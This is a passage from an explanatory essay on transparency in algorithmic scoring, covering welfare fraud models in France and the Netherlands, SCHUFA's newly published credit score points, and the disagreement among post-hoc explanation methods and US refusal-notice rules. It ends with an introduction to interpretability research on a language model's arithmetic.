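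Most of the people the model flags are probably not trying to cheat. In 2024 its predecessor prompted 166,000 checks, including nearly half of all on-the-spot inspections, and only 7% of those checks ended in a finding of fraud. A published list of common causes of overpayment might have reminded a parent who forgot to report a student's summer job. Cnaf itself plans to use the model to help prevent overpayments.

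It also plans to compare the model's results with those of random selection, which could show whether publication makes the model less accurate. The comparison will be hard to interpret because automatic income declarations are meanwhile changing the errors claimants make.

Publishing the inputs does not show whom the model flags. Single parenthood is not an input, but Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025) records that single-parent families made up 43% of the highest-scoring 5% under the old model and make up 43% or 40% under the new one, depending on the version. These families have large overpayments more often than average (31% against 18%) and account for 27% of all such cases, which implies that they are only about 16% of households. The claimants gave the court Cnaf's internal study of these effects, which some of them had received as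 members of its ethics committee. According to the claimants, Cnaf replied that the study was not reliable. Cnaf maintains that its targeting is justified because it has too few inspectors to check everyone.

Ten more organisations joined the case in January 2026. In *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), La Quadrature du Net welcomed the published code but called transparency alone insufficient. The group wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the CJEU. Written arguments were due to close at the end of January, and the claimants expected a hearing in the spring, according to a press release from ENAR, an anti-racism network that had joined them.

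### Mistakes that outsiders found

In 2021 a Rotterdam councillor said there was "no bias in both the input and output" of the city's model. The journalists could test that claim because they had the files. They found that the training records included only 52 people under 27, while a representative set would have had about 880. Age was the model's most important input, but the records contained very little evidence about the young people it rated as risky. About half the people had a 0 for native language, and the city did not know what the 0 meant. The model also registered only whether caseworkers had filled in the comment field, so a note that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" counted the same as a note that she did.

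Claimants could not have exploited most of these mistakes, and the city needed to know about them. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings, which matched its own tests, and agreed that command of Dutch was an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. By then it had changed the inputs four times and, in 2021, stopped using the model. The disclosure therefore did not expose a system still in use, but it might have helped people guess the inputs of a successor, since 70% of the inputs had stayed the same between the 2017–2018 and 2020–2021 versions. Rotterdam declined to share details of the replacement it was developing.

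The SyRI court had said that nobody could verify whether a secret model discriminated. In Rotterdam, outsiders checked a model for discrimination without the city having to show a working version to the people it scored. They could not establish whether high-scoring groups broke the rules more often, because the city withheld the results of its investigations.

Amsterdam measured such errors in a trial of Smart Check, a model it developed with outside scrutiny to select welfare applications for closer checks. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analysed the project in 2025. An early version wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants, and the developers adjusted the training data to correct this. In the live pilot, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than the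 caseworkers, and the city abandoned it.

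## The German credit score that went from secret formula to published points

In March 2026 the private credit bureau SCHUFA published the points behind its main score, although Germany's highest civil court had once allowed it to keep its formula secret. SCHUFA says it holds data on about 68 million people, which is nearly every adult in Germany according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a review by vzbv, the country's federation of consumer organisations. Banks, phone companies and online shops regularly ask SCHUFA about a customer before they open an account, sign a contract or send goods on credit.

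### The formula in court

For years SCHUFA gave two reasons for keeping its formula secret. Competitors could copy it, and consumers who knew it could manipulate their scores.

In January 2014 the Federal Court of Justice accepted the formula as a trade secret. The claimant, who had at first failed to get finance for a car, wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at her score. The court held that she could learn which data about her had gone into the score, but not how much each item counted or which group of people SCHUFA had compared her with. She therefore could not find out whether a particular fact had helped or harmed her.

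SCHUFA now says that credit inquiries made up 40% of its old bank score, a weight that customers could not see at the time. It also says that every credit card inquiry through a comparison website automatically led to an inquiry at SCHUFA. Someone who compared several cards to find the cheapest may therefore have lowered her own score, and under the 2014 ruling SCHUFA did not have to tell her.

German courts became more demanding after the CJEU's rulings in the SCHUFA and CK cases. On 19 November 2025, the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which had referred the SCHUFA case to the CJEU, ruled that a score of 85.96% had to be explained. The old scores were percentages, and this one is hard to interpret even roughly. If it is read as the probability that someone will pay, there is about a one-in-seven chance that they won't, but many people would take 86% for a good mark.

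The Federal Court of Justice returned to the subject on 21 October 2026, in four cases brought by people who had asked SCHUFA about their scores. According to *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026), SCHUFA had sent them tables of their scores, the estimated probability that they would pay, and the types of data used, with the default risk attached to each. They also wanted to know the method, and a court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to tell them more.

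The Federal Court of Justice sent all four cases back to Dresden. *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the court held that SCHUFA owes an explanation of the calculation only if the score was decisive for something with serious consequences, such as a refused contract. Claimants have to prove this, but courts will presume that the score was the reason if SCHUFA sent it to a company that turned the customer down soon afterwards. Where the right to an explanation applies, the letters that SCHUFA sent in 2023 were not enough. The Dresden court still has to decide how much detail is required.

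Austria's Supreme Administrative Court had ruled similarly four months earlier. This right comes too late for someone who wants to know her chances before she applies for a loan. A published scoring formula can help her because she can work out her score in advance.

### Adding up one consumer's score

The new score runs from 100 to 999 and is the sum of the points for twelve criteria. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent score for credit checks, and says consumers and companies now see the same number. SCHUFA also has a web page for each criterion, which lists the points for each answer and briefly explains them.

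Payment defaults count most. Companies may report an unpaid bill only if the customer has not disputed it and has had at least two written reminders, the first at least four weeks earlier. Someone with no recorded default gets 264 points, according to SCHUFA. Someone who has just settled one gets 100, which rises to 135 after a year and 152 after two. While a default remains unpaid, SCHUFA calculates no score and tells companies only that the default exists.

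Jana is an invented consumer who has always paid her bills. She has had the same flat and the same bank account, with an overdraft, for ten years. She has never had a credit card, but she once bought a sofa in instalments and has paid it off. Two companies outside banking, a phone company and an online shop, have asked SCHUFA about her in the past year, several months apart.

Those facts determine Jana's points on eight of the criteria. The other four include recent applications for bank accounts and recent instalment loans. They can add at most 280 points, because the eight have a combined maximum of 719 and the scale ends at 999. For simplicity, suppose Jana gets all 280. The last column shows her score if she moves house and nothing else changes.

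| Criterion | Jana's situation | Points | Points after moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | None | 264 | 264 |
| Oldest bank contract | 10 years | 49 | 49 |
| Oldest credit card | No card | 24 | 24 |
| Time at current address | 10 years, then new | 63 | 0 |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | Two | 71 | 71 |
| Instalment loan | Fully repaid | 19 | 19 |
| Property loan or guarantee | None | 0 | 0 |
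| Identity check | Reported to SCHUFA | 38 | 38 |
| Four other criteria | Full points assumed | 280 | 280 |
| **Total** | | **808** | **745** |

Jana loses 63 points when she moves and drops out of the top band, which starts at 776 according to the expatriate guide Expatica. SCHUFA explains that she gets no points for her new address during the first seven months and six points after that. She will need to stay for ten years to recover all 63. If a lender that requires 776 points turned her down, she could work out that she would have passed if she had not moved. Langenbucher and Bauer saw a danger in letting bureaus explain their own scores, because the bureaus would choose the counterfactuals, but Jana would not have to rely on SCHUFA for hers.

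She can also work out how a future purchase would change her score. Suppose she furnishes the new flat by ordering on account from two online shops, and both ask SCHUFA about her. If they ask more than 28 days apart, she will have four inquiries for the year. Four or more earn no points, so her score will fall to 674. SCHUFA counts repeated inquiries within 28 days only once, so if she places both orders in the same week, she will have three inquiries, worth 40 points, and a score of 714.

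If Jana gets her first credit card, her 24 points for having no card drop to zero for six months, according to SCHUFA. They then rise to 14, and to 23 once the card is a year old, so for more than a year she would have had more points without it. SCHUFA explains that a person without a card poses no credit risk from one, while a new cardholder has yet to show that she can handle it. This reasoning is coherent, but a consumer who took out a card to build a record of reliability might not expect to lose points.

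People in Germany can now look up everything the Vienna court's expert said CK needed to repeat her calculation, except their own data. The intervals are exact to the day. Someone who has lived at an address for a year and 30 days still gets six points, and moves up a category the next day.

In Felten's terms, SCHUFA explains the score fully but justifies it only in outline, because its pages leave out the evidence for the weights. For the address, SCHUFA says only that people who have recently moved are statistically more likely to get into payment difficulties. It does not say how much more likely, or why the longest stay at an address should be worth 94 points when the oldest bank contract is worth at most 69.

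### The scores that companies actually use

Jana can calculate her new score, but a company that turns her down may have used an older one. SCHUFA said that by mid-2026 about 25% of the companies that had bought its older industry scores were using the new one, including only eight of its 100 largest customers. It expected about half of all customers, and 25 of the largest 100, to have switched by the end of 2026. Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get approval before changing scores, so SCHUFA is allowing until the end of 2028 to phase out the six industry scores.

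Until then, many customers will face a milder form of CK's problem in Vienna. A German applicant may look up a score of 808 points, be refused by a company that still uses an older score, and be unable to tell from the published table why the older score was lower. The statement that companies and consumers see the same number is true only for companies that have switched.

Some of the other scores will also remain after the changeover. In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that SCHUFA had offered banks a separate mortgage score since summer 2025, and that banks requested it about 300 times a week. Some large customers can get extra data drawn from a pool of 40 criteria. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) summarises the investigation and SCHUFA's reply that it had never promised to offer only one score and that the new one replaces only the six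 industry scores.

The reply may be accurate, but it does not help a mortgage applicant. Three hundred requests a week is few for a bureau with records on 68 million people, but a mortgage is probably the largest loan most of those people will ever ask for. Both vzbv and AlgorithmWatch objected that consumers cannot follow these additional assessments in the same way.

### What became of the reasons for secrecy

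The points can no longer be a trade secret, because anyone can look them up on SCHUFA's website. A competitor could copy the eight rows of Jana's table in a few minutes. But to score her, it would also need to know whether she has unpaid debts, how long she has had her account and how many companies have asked about her. SCHUFA knows these things because banks, shops and phone companies report them or ask it for information. Those records are much harder to copy than a list of points, and SCHUFA has not published them.

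This suggests that the court in 2014 protected something less valuable than it seemed, at least for a bureau of SCHUFA's size. A small bureau with ordinary data and an unusually good formula would have more to lose from publishing it. SCHUFA also still keeps some secrecy, since the mortgage score and the old industry scores remain unexplained. If its sales fall as customers switch, the argument from competition would look stronger, but the drop could also mean that lenders found the new score less useful.

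Complexity was never a good reason to keep the formula secret, because a single old score could use far fewer criteria than the 250 often cited. When SCHUFA launched an online simulator that let people estimate a rough bank score, The Paypers reported that the score used 17 parameters. Sources differ on the larger number. PwC Legal says the previous method used approximately 250 data points, while BIIA, a trade association for the business information industry, says SCHUFA chose the twelve new criteria from 250 possible ones. Hesse puts the earlier number at around 100. Going from 17 to twelve is a modest simplification. The larger change is that consumers can now see how much each criterion counts.

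Much of the new score does not meet Cofone and Strandburg's conditions for harmful gaming. A person gets 264 points for having no recorded defaults, and the honest way to keep them is to pay bills on time, which is what lenders want. Another 244 points depend on the age of the oldest bank contract, the oldest credit card and the current address. Nobody can backdate these, and each takes between 15 and 20 years to reach its maximum. Together these four criteria make up just over half of the scale.

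Other criteria are easier to influence. When Jana ordered from two shops in the same week instead of two months apart, she saved 40 points without becoming any more likely to pay. She could also take out a small instalment loan just to repay it, but she would gain little. SCHUFA gives nothing for an open loan, nine points for never having had one and 19 for one repaid in full. A consumer with no loan history would lose nine points at first and gain ten overall. She might also lose points under the criterion for recent loans. Repaying the loan would still give lenders some real evidence about her.

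SCHUFA, which used to warn of manipulation, now advises people on how to get more points. It recommends taking out one large loan instead of several small ones, keeping financial products for a long time, and applying for new ones within a short period. If the advice leads someone to borrow more carefully when she would otherwise have taken out five small loans, she becomes a better borrower and her score rises. But if she only moves her applications closer together, her score rises without her becoming a better borrower. SCHUFA has limited this problem by giving inquiries about half the weight they had in the old bank score.

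As in Nairobi, measurement is needed to tell whether publication has made the score less accurate. In its introduction to the new score, SCHUFA says that the previous generation dated from 2016 and that consumers have since taken out more very small loans and used comparison websites more. It gives no figure for how well the new score predicts defaults, how that compares with the old scores, or how much accuracy it expects to lose as people respond to the points.

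SCHUFA is well placed to find out. It will supply both old and new scores until the end of 2028, so it could calculate both for the same people and see which better predicts who fails to pay. If the published score did well at first and then lost accuracy faster than the secret ones, manipulation would be a plausible cause. The comparison would be imperfect, because people who follow the published advice may change their old scores too, and defaults take time to appear. But it would cost much less than the Kenyan experiment, since SCHUFA already has the behaviour and payment records.

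A regulator could ask for the same figures, though it may not be BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor. BaFin said in *Role of supervisors in the use of credit scores* (2019) that it does not supervise credit bureaus or monitor their calculation systems.

### Complaints about a score that people can read

Between March and May 2026, consumer advice centres across Germany heard from people unhappy with the new score, and vzbv reviewed the advisers' written accounts. Many knew the criteria and thought they made no sense. One asked what his flat had to do with his finances. Another said the credit card criterion seemed to reward living on borrowed money. Several had switched bank, electricity supplier or phone company to save money and believed they had lost points for it.

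Like the applicants in Felten's sock example, these consumers understood the rule and still thought it absurd. SCHUFA says the criteria predict defaults. For instance, it gives 55 points to anyone who has a property loan or guarantees someone else's, because such people default less often and a bank has already checked their finances closely. Even if that is true, it could seem unfair to a tenant with savings, which the score does not count. One man told an adviser that he scored 695 despite having more than 300,000 euros available and no debts.

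A 22-year-old complained that the score treated ordinary facts about being young as risks. According to the consumer guide Biallo, SCHUFA says that age is not a criterion, but several criteria depend on it indirectly. If a man opens an account with an overdraft and gets a credit card on his 18th birthday, then at 22 he has 23 of the 69 points for his oldest bank contract and at most 59 of the 81 for his card. However well he has behaved, he is at least 68 points short of the maximum. This alone would not keep him out of the top band, but it leaves him less room to lose points by moving for a job.

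Other people did not understand their scores even with the points available. Some had been rated excellent under the old system but only acceptable under the new one, although their finances had not changed, and they wanted to know why. The new table explains every point of the new score, but they would also need the old formula to explain the difference, and that is still secret. Those who wrote to SCHUFA told advisers that they had received general information or no answer.

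One complaint shows a benefit of publishing the points. A man said that SCHUFA had the wrong move-in date for his current address and would correct it only if he paid for an official certificate of residence. He can now look up the points for the right and wrong dates, subtract, and decide whether the certificate is worth the fee. Glenn Rodríguez, by contrast, needed other prisoners' papers to find out how much the wrong answer on his COMPAS form mattered. The German man still has to pay for the certificate if he wants the correction, and he had not been able to find out where the wrong date came from.

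Some people felt forced to make decisions with the score in mind, for example by staying with an expensive provider. This is a real drawback of publishing a rule, and it resembles the effort that applicants in Hardt's model waste on faking points. But the old score could also penalise people for shopping around, and they could not take that into account because they did not know about it. Publication lets them choose between the cheaper contract and the points, although a better score would not make them choose.

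vzbv warns that its review cannot show how common any of these problems are, either among people who seek advice or in the population. Advisers write up cases that strike them as unusual, and someone who is satisfied with a score of 850 has no reason to visit an advice centre. The review therefore cannot show whether publication has made people trust SCHUFA more or less overall. Controlled experiments are better suited to that question.

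According to vzbv, SCHUFA says it is working on solutions to the complaints about switching contracts. The difficulty is partly legal. Data protection rules can prevent a bureau from counting a contract indefinitely after it ends, so if a customer leaves a bank after 15 years, those years may no longer count towards their score. Consumers could identify this defect because they could see the criteria.

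### Section 37a

Since November 2026 Germany has had a law specifically on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act. Parliament had debated an earlier version in May 2024 and later passed the section as part of a law implementing an EU directive on consumer credit. According to vzbv, it is the country's first comprehensive statutory basis for scoring. It sets requirements for transparency, for letting people follow how a score came about, and for the data a bureau may use. People still have to rely on the GDPR to enforce their individual rights.

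SCHUFA published its points eight months before the section took effect, so its new score can't show what the law achieves. The older industry scores and the mortgage score are a better test. In June, vzbv asked whether the new rules would reliably cover every score that companies buy from outside, and what could be done if they did not. It also asked how consumers would learn what effect a score had on a particular loan or phone contract. They can't learn that from a table of points, because each company sets its own minimum score. Jana, for example, does not know whether her bank requires 700 points or 776.

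## How one loan refusal can be given several different explanations

Jana could work out for herself why a lender turned her down, because SCHUFA publishes the points behind her score. If a lender's model is secret or too complicated for an applicant to calculate, the applicant has to rely on whatever explanation the lender sends. The lender could often truthfully send any of several explanations, each with a different main reason.

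### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO, the company behind the most widely used credit score in the United States, ran a public contest called the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. It released real, anonymised applications for home equity lines of credit, which let homeowners borrow against the value of their homes. The applicants had asked for $5,000 to $150,000, according to Quartz. Entrants received 23 facts about each applicant and had to predict who would repay satisfactorily, then explain both their model as a whole and its individual predictions.

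*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes the two-layer model entered by a team from Duke University and elsewhere. The first layer combines related facts into subscores, and the second combines the subscores into a risk of default. The model also obeys FICO's rule that some inputs may push the risk in only one direction. For instance, an extra missed payment should never make someone look safer. Anyone with the model can trace a prediction back through the subscores to the facts, so the explanation comes from the calculation itself. Entrants could instead train a black box, a model whose workings people can't follow, and explain its results with a separate method.

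The team gave up little accuracy. As with COMPAS, most methods performed about equally well. Chen and colleagues connect this to the 23 inputs, each of which already means something to a person. In a later paper, *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), the team puts the model's AUC at around 0.80, which means that if you pick one borrower who repaid and one who didn't, the model rates the defaulter as riskier about 80% of the time.

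IBM took first place with an even simpler model, two rules with three conditions each. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), IBM's own account, reports that the model was right 72% of the time, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. The Duke team objected that such a model is unlikely to rank applicants well by risk. Two yes-or-no rules can't distinguish a slightly risky applicant from a very risky one, which matters to a lender that charges riskier borrowers more interest.

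In the judging, data scientists who knew the field saw an entry's explanations without its predictions and had to work out what the model would predict. FICO also timed them. This was a sensible test, because an explanation that misdescribed the model would have led them to wrong answers. But the judges were experts with no stake in the result, and an explanation that helps them predict a model's output may be of little use to someone who wants a loan.

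Chen and colleagues wondered whether FICO would even want to release a model like theirs, since it might benefit from keeping a "secret sauce".

### Three ways to explain one refusal

A lender that uses a black box needs a post-hoc explanation for its decisions. Three kinds are common, and they are easiest to compare on a simple score, even though such a score wouldn't need them. Suppose a lender gives one point for every thousand dollars of income and five for every year of credit history, and approves anyone who scores at least 80. Daniel earns $40,000 and has two years of credit history, so he scores 50 and the lender refuses him.

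The best-known method for building a simple local model is LIME. The program makes many slightly altered copies of Daniel's application, some with a higher income and some with a longer history, and runs them through the lender's model. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to the copies that most resemble his application, and presents the weights in that sum as the explanation. For a neural network, the weights would hold only for applicants similar to Daniel, and they would depend on how the program defined "similar".

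Daniel's lender already uses a weighted sum, so the program would recover the same weights, one point per thousand dollars of income and five per year of history. These weights depend on the units, so the larger number for history doesn't mean that history matters more than income. If the lender recorded history in months, each month would be worth about 0.4 points and income would appear to matter more. Programs can put the inputs on a common scale first, but someone has to choose the scale.

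Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The method called SHAP uses them to divide a model's result among its inputs. It starts from a baseline, such as the average applicant, and swaps in Daniel's facts one at a time, recording how much each swap changes the score. The order of the swaps can matter, so it averages over all possible orders. Suppose the average applicant earns $50,000 and has five years of history, and write f(50, 5) for that person's score. The Shapley value of Daniel's income is then

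½[f(40, 5) − f(50, 5)] + ½[f(40, 2) − f(50, 2)] = ½(65 − 75) + ½(50 − 60) = −10.

The same calculation gives −15 for his history. Together they account for the whole difference between his 50 points and the average applicant's 75.

Here both orders give the same answer because the score is a simple sum. If the lender also took six points off anyone with both an income under $45,000 and less than three years of history, whichever fact the program swapped last would trigger the penalty. Averaging the two orders would assign three points to each fact. With 23 inputs there are more than eight million combinations, so programs usually estimate the averages or use shortcuts that suit the type of model.

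A counterfactual explanation is found by searching for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) describes the ideal counterfactual as the "closest possible world" in which the result is different, but notes that there are usually many to choose from. Daniel needs 30 more points, which he would get with $30,000 more income, six more years of history, or a mixture of the two.

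To find the closest of these, a program has to compare dollars with years. According to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019), most researchers divide each change by the median absolute deviation, which measures how far applicants typically are from the middle value. If this deviation is $10,000 for income and three years for history, the extra income Daniel needed counts as 3 units and the extra history as 2, so the program reports the history. If another lender uses the same points and limit but its applicants' incomes vary twice as much, the extra income counts as only 1.5 units, and the program reports the income instead.

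### Choosing whom to compare him with

Shapley values depend on the baseline in a similar way. The lender could compare Daniel with all its applicants, or with the ones it approved, who on average earn $65,000 and have six years of history.

| Daniel compared with | Points behind on income | Points behind on history | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant ($50,000, 5 years) | 10 | 15 | Short history |
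| Average approved applicant ($65,000, 6 years) | 25 | 20 | Low income |

Both explanations are correct. One is about why Daniel scored worse than applicants in general, and the other is about why he scored worse than people who got a loan. Better software would not settle which is the real reason, because they answer different questions.

More than one explanation is possible even though the score is very simple. Both explanations are short and accurate about what produced the result, but each leaves out something Daniel might want to know.

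The lender may have a reason to prefer one explanation over the others. Young people and recent immigrants tend to have short credit histories, and American law forbids lenders to discriminate by age or national origin. A lender that wanted to avoid questions about how it treats either group could give Daniel the explanation about his income. It could even calculate several explanations for every refusal and send whichever was hardest to contest. Unlike the account CK received in Vienna, the letter would describe the calculation that actually decided the case. Companies can also falsify explanations, but they may not need to if they have several true ones to choose from.

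### Data scientists and conflicting explanations

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all said that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They said methods disagreed if they picked out different inputs as most important, ranked them differently, or differed on whether an input had helped or hurt.

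The researchers turned these complaints into measurements. The simplest takes the k most important inputs according to each method and calculates

agreement = (number of inputs on both lists) / k.

If two lists of five inputs share three, their agreement is 0.6. Stricter versions of this measure also require the shared inputs to have the same rank or the same direction of effect. Krishna and colleagues tested six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed across different types of data and model.

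They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists who regularly worked with explanation methods, and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either fell back on an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. An applicant who receives one explanation cannot know that another method would have produced a different one.

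One interviewee had seen two explanations of a loan refusal, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal and one in which it counted against it, and thought the prediction trustworthy only under the first. One of the methods may have been wrong, but explanations that point in opposite directions can both be correct. Suppose a model gives the most points to people who have been in their job for two to four years, fewer to those with one year and the fewest to those with five or more. For an applicant with one year, a local model would show that her short time in the job lowered her score, because a little longer would have raised it. A comparison with an average applicant who has six years would show that it helped her, because six years earns fewer points than one.

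### What a counterfactual takes for granted

A counterfactual such as "you would have got the loan with $30,000 more income" sounds like advice, and an applicant may act on it. Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions behind such advice.

An explanation that suggests changing an input assumes that the change corresponds to something a person can do. Suppose a lender counts both income and time in the current job, and the explanation tells an applicant that he needs a higher income. If he changes jobs to earn more, his time in the job goes back to zero, and the lender may refuse him again. If he stays and waits for a raise, both inputs improve, so he needs a smaller raise than the explanation suggested. The explanation may not have mentioned time in the job, in which case he could not know from it that changing jobs would count against him.

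The second assumption is that the spread of the lender's data shows how hard each change is. Daniel has no way to speed up six years of credit history, but a distance of 2 units makes it look easier than a raise. The same change can also be harder for one person than for another. To judge the difficulty properly, a lender would have to know about an applicant's health, family and plans, and Barocas and colleagues point out that collecting this information would invade the privacy of the people it was meant to help.

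Advice about a loan also ignores the rest of a person's life. Someone who wants to change jobs for better health insurance would be foolish to stay just to build up time in the current one. The advice also assumes that the model will stay the same, that moving in the recommended direction always helps, and that the only question is whether the applicant gets a loan. Lenders retrain their models regularly, so Daniel could spend six years building a credit history only to find that the required length had risen. Barocas and colleagues mention a proposal to treat a counterfactual as a promise, which would oblige the lender to approve anyone who made the recommended changes. Lenders also set interest rates, so a lender could tell a customer how to qualify for a loan at 15% without explaining how to qualify for one at 8%, and could pick the rate that earns it the most.

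The company could leave more of the choice to the applicant by sending several counterfactuals or providing an online tool for trying out changes. But each additional answer reveals more of the model. A single counterfactual protects the company's secrets by leaving out most of the model, which also lets the company choose what the applicant learns.

### An explainer with something to lose

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, turn this freedom of choice into an argument against relying on such explanations in law. They distinguish cooperative situations, in which everybody wants the same thing, from adversarial ones. A company that builds a program to detect skin cancer and the doctors who use it both want it to work, so they can try several explanation methods and treat each as a clue. A bank and the customer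 it has refused have opposing interests. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Most situations in which the law calls for an explanation are adversarial.
2. In such a situation the company has no incentive to give real insight into its system, and a good reason to make its decision hard to contest.
3. Post-hoc methods offer the company many explanations of the same decision, so it can pick one that suits it without anyone noticing.
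4. An outsider can at best check that the explanation is consistent with the decision.
5. Therefore post-hoc explanations can't deliver the transparency that the law is meant to provide.

Daniel's case and the disagreements that Krishna and colleagues measured strongly support the third premise. The second premise concerns incentives, and Bordt and colleagues don't need to show that most lenders act on them. If some do, and their letters look the same as other lenders' letters, customers can't tell which ones to believe.

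The fourth premise depends on who the outsider is. A regulator with access to the model could calculate the explanations the company didn't send and check whether it regularly left out the awkward ones. Bordt and colleagues would reply that someone with that much access should test the decisions directly, as the journalists did with Rotterdam's welfare model. This is a good answer for regulators, but it is less help to Daniel, who wants to know about his own loan and can't run any tests on the model.

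Bordt and colleagues conclude that a society that won't allow companies this discretion would have to ban black boxes and favour interpretable models. But Daniel's lender already has an interpretable model, and it could still choose whether to cite his income or his history as long as it kept the points secret. Jana is better off because her score is simple and public, so she can make any comparison she likes.

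### Checking an explanation or fixing the method

An inspector can test whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it names what actually produced the result. Counterfactuals are the easiest to test, since the inspector only has to run the model again with the changed facts. For a list of important inputs, Krishna and colleagues describe a check that retrains the model without those inputs and measures how much worse it gets. That requires access to the model and its training data, which the people who need the explanation often lack. Another check compares the list with the inputs known to matter, but for real black boxes those are usually unknown.

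Checks like these can expose a false explanation but not a selective one. Both of Daniel's explanations would pass.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes another approach, which is to train a model so that different methods give more similar explanations of its results. The developer can adjust how much the methods disagree. This would leave a company fewer different explanations to choose from. But even if two methods agree, both can leave out what the applicant most needs to know, and changing the baseline could still change the explanation.

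A regulator could also specify in advance the comparison group and scale that every lender must use, so that lenders could no longer pick a different method for each customer. The regulator would first have to decide what kind of explanation it wanted, and even counterfactuals come in several kinds. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) separates those that give sufficient reasons from those that give necessary ones. An extra $30,000 of income would be sufficient to get Daniel his loan but not necessary, since six more years of history would also get it. The paper finds that nearly all existing programs belong to one family, which gives sufficient reasons for individual cases. A regulator that adopted whatever most programs already do would therefore be choosing this kind of explanation without having considered the others.

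The choice also depends on what the explanation is for. An applicant who wants a loan next year needs to know what is easiest to change, while one who suspects discrimination needs to know what counted most, even if it can't be changed. Barocas and colleagues warn that a counterfactual may hide what counted most. Requiring one explanation of each kind would serve both applicants better than any single method, though it would reveal a little more.

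### Notices of refusal in the United States

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending, has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B sets out the details. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes the relevant section, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, with an official interpretation. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

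The lender must give the principal reasons, and these must describe factors it actually scored. It can't leave one out, even if the applicant wouldn't see how that factor, such as the age of a car, relates to repaying a loan. But it needn't say how or why a factor counted. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short, so the notice can be much vaguer than a counterfactual. The interpretation sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help.

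It also lets the lender choose how to select the reasons for a refusal. It suggests finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who scored at or just above the minimum. The lender may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results to either.

Suppose the people who just passed at Daniel's lender earn $60,000 on average and have four years of history. He is 20 points behind them on income and 10 on history, so income is the main reason for his refusal. If the lender compares him with all applicants instead, the main reason is history. The regulation allows both methods. A careful lender with only two inputs would probably give both reasons, so the choice of method would hardly matter. But FICO's data has 23 inputs, and there is room for only about four reasons, so the method could decide which ones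 an applicant hears about.

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these duties apply to newer models. Circular 2022-03 covered credit decisions based on complex algorithms. Circular 2023-03 (2023) said that lenders using AI could not rely on the checklist of reasons in the CFPB's sample forms if those reasons did not accurately or specifically identify why they had refused someone. The CFPB withdrew both in May 2025, along with 65 other documents, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It said it wanted to reduce the compliance burden and was cutting back its own enforcement, and that the withdrawal was not necessarily final. A list that the law firm Morgan Lewis updated in April 2026 still showed both as withdrawn.

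The duty to give specific and accurate reasons did not disappear with the circulars, which were guidance. Regulation B changed in July 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the main changes removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted credit programmes for particular groups. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* still requires lenders to give the actual reasons for a refusal, and still lets them choose how to select those reasons.

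## What tracing a language model's arithmetic shows about complexity

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, had to build a special method to find out how one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59, even though they can see everything inside it. Unlike a refused borrower, who rarely gets to see the lender's model, they have all the weights, can run the model as often as they like, and can change any number inside it while it runs. Nobody has a reason to keep trade secrets from them or to worry that they will game the system.

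### Why reading the weights explains nothing

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each token is to come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, which passes through many layers. Attention layers copy information from one token to another, so the calculation at an equals sign can use the digits before it. Other layers consist of neurons, which are weighted mixtures of their inputs, like the intermediate values in a small credit-scoring network.

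Anyone with a calculator could check any single step in a language model's computation. But as Anthropic observed in 2023, researchers know the mathematics of a trained network exactly without knowing why it leads to the behaviour they see. Suppose the weight connecting neuron 4,112 to neuron 9,805 is 0.037. Nobody can work out from that number what either neuron is for, and the weight's effect on an answer depends on billions of others. The number came from training, so no programmer had a reason for choosing it. Reading a billion weights at one per second would take almost 32 years, and the reader still wouldn't know how the model adds.

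### Looking for parts that mean something

An explanation needs parts that a person can name, but many neurons, the obvious candidates, appeared to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, from an image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. By contrast, if a neuron responded only to numbers ending in 6, a researcher could label it and see what it affects. The usual explanation for the mixed responses was superposition, the idea that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts.

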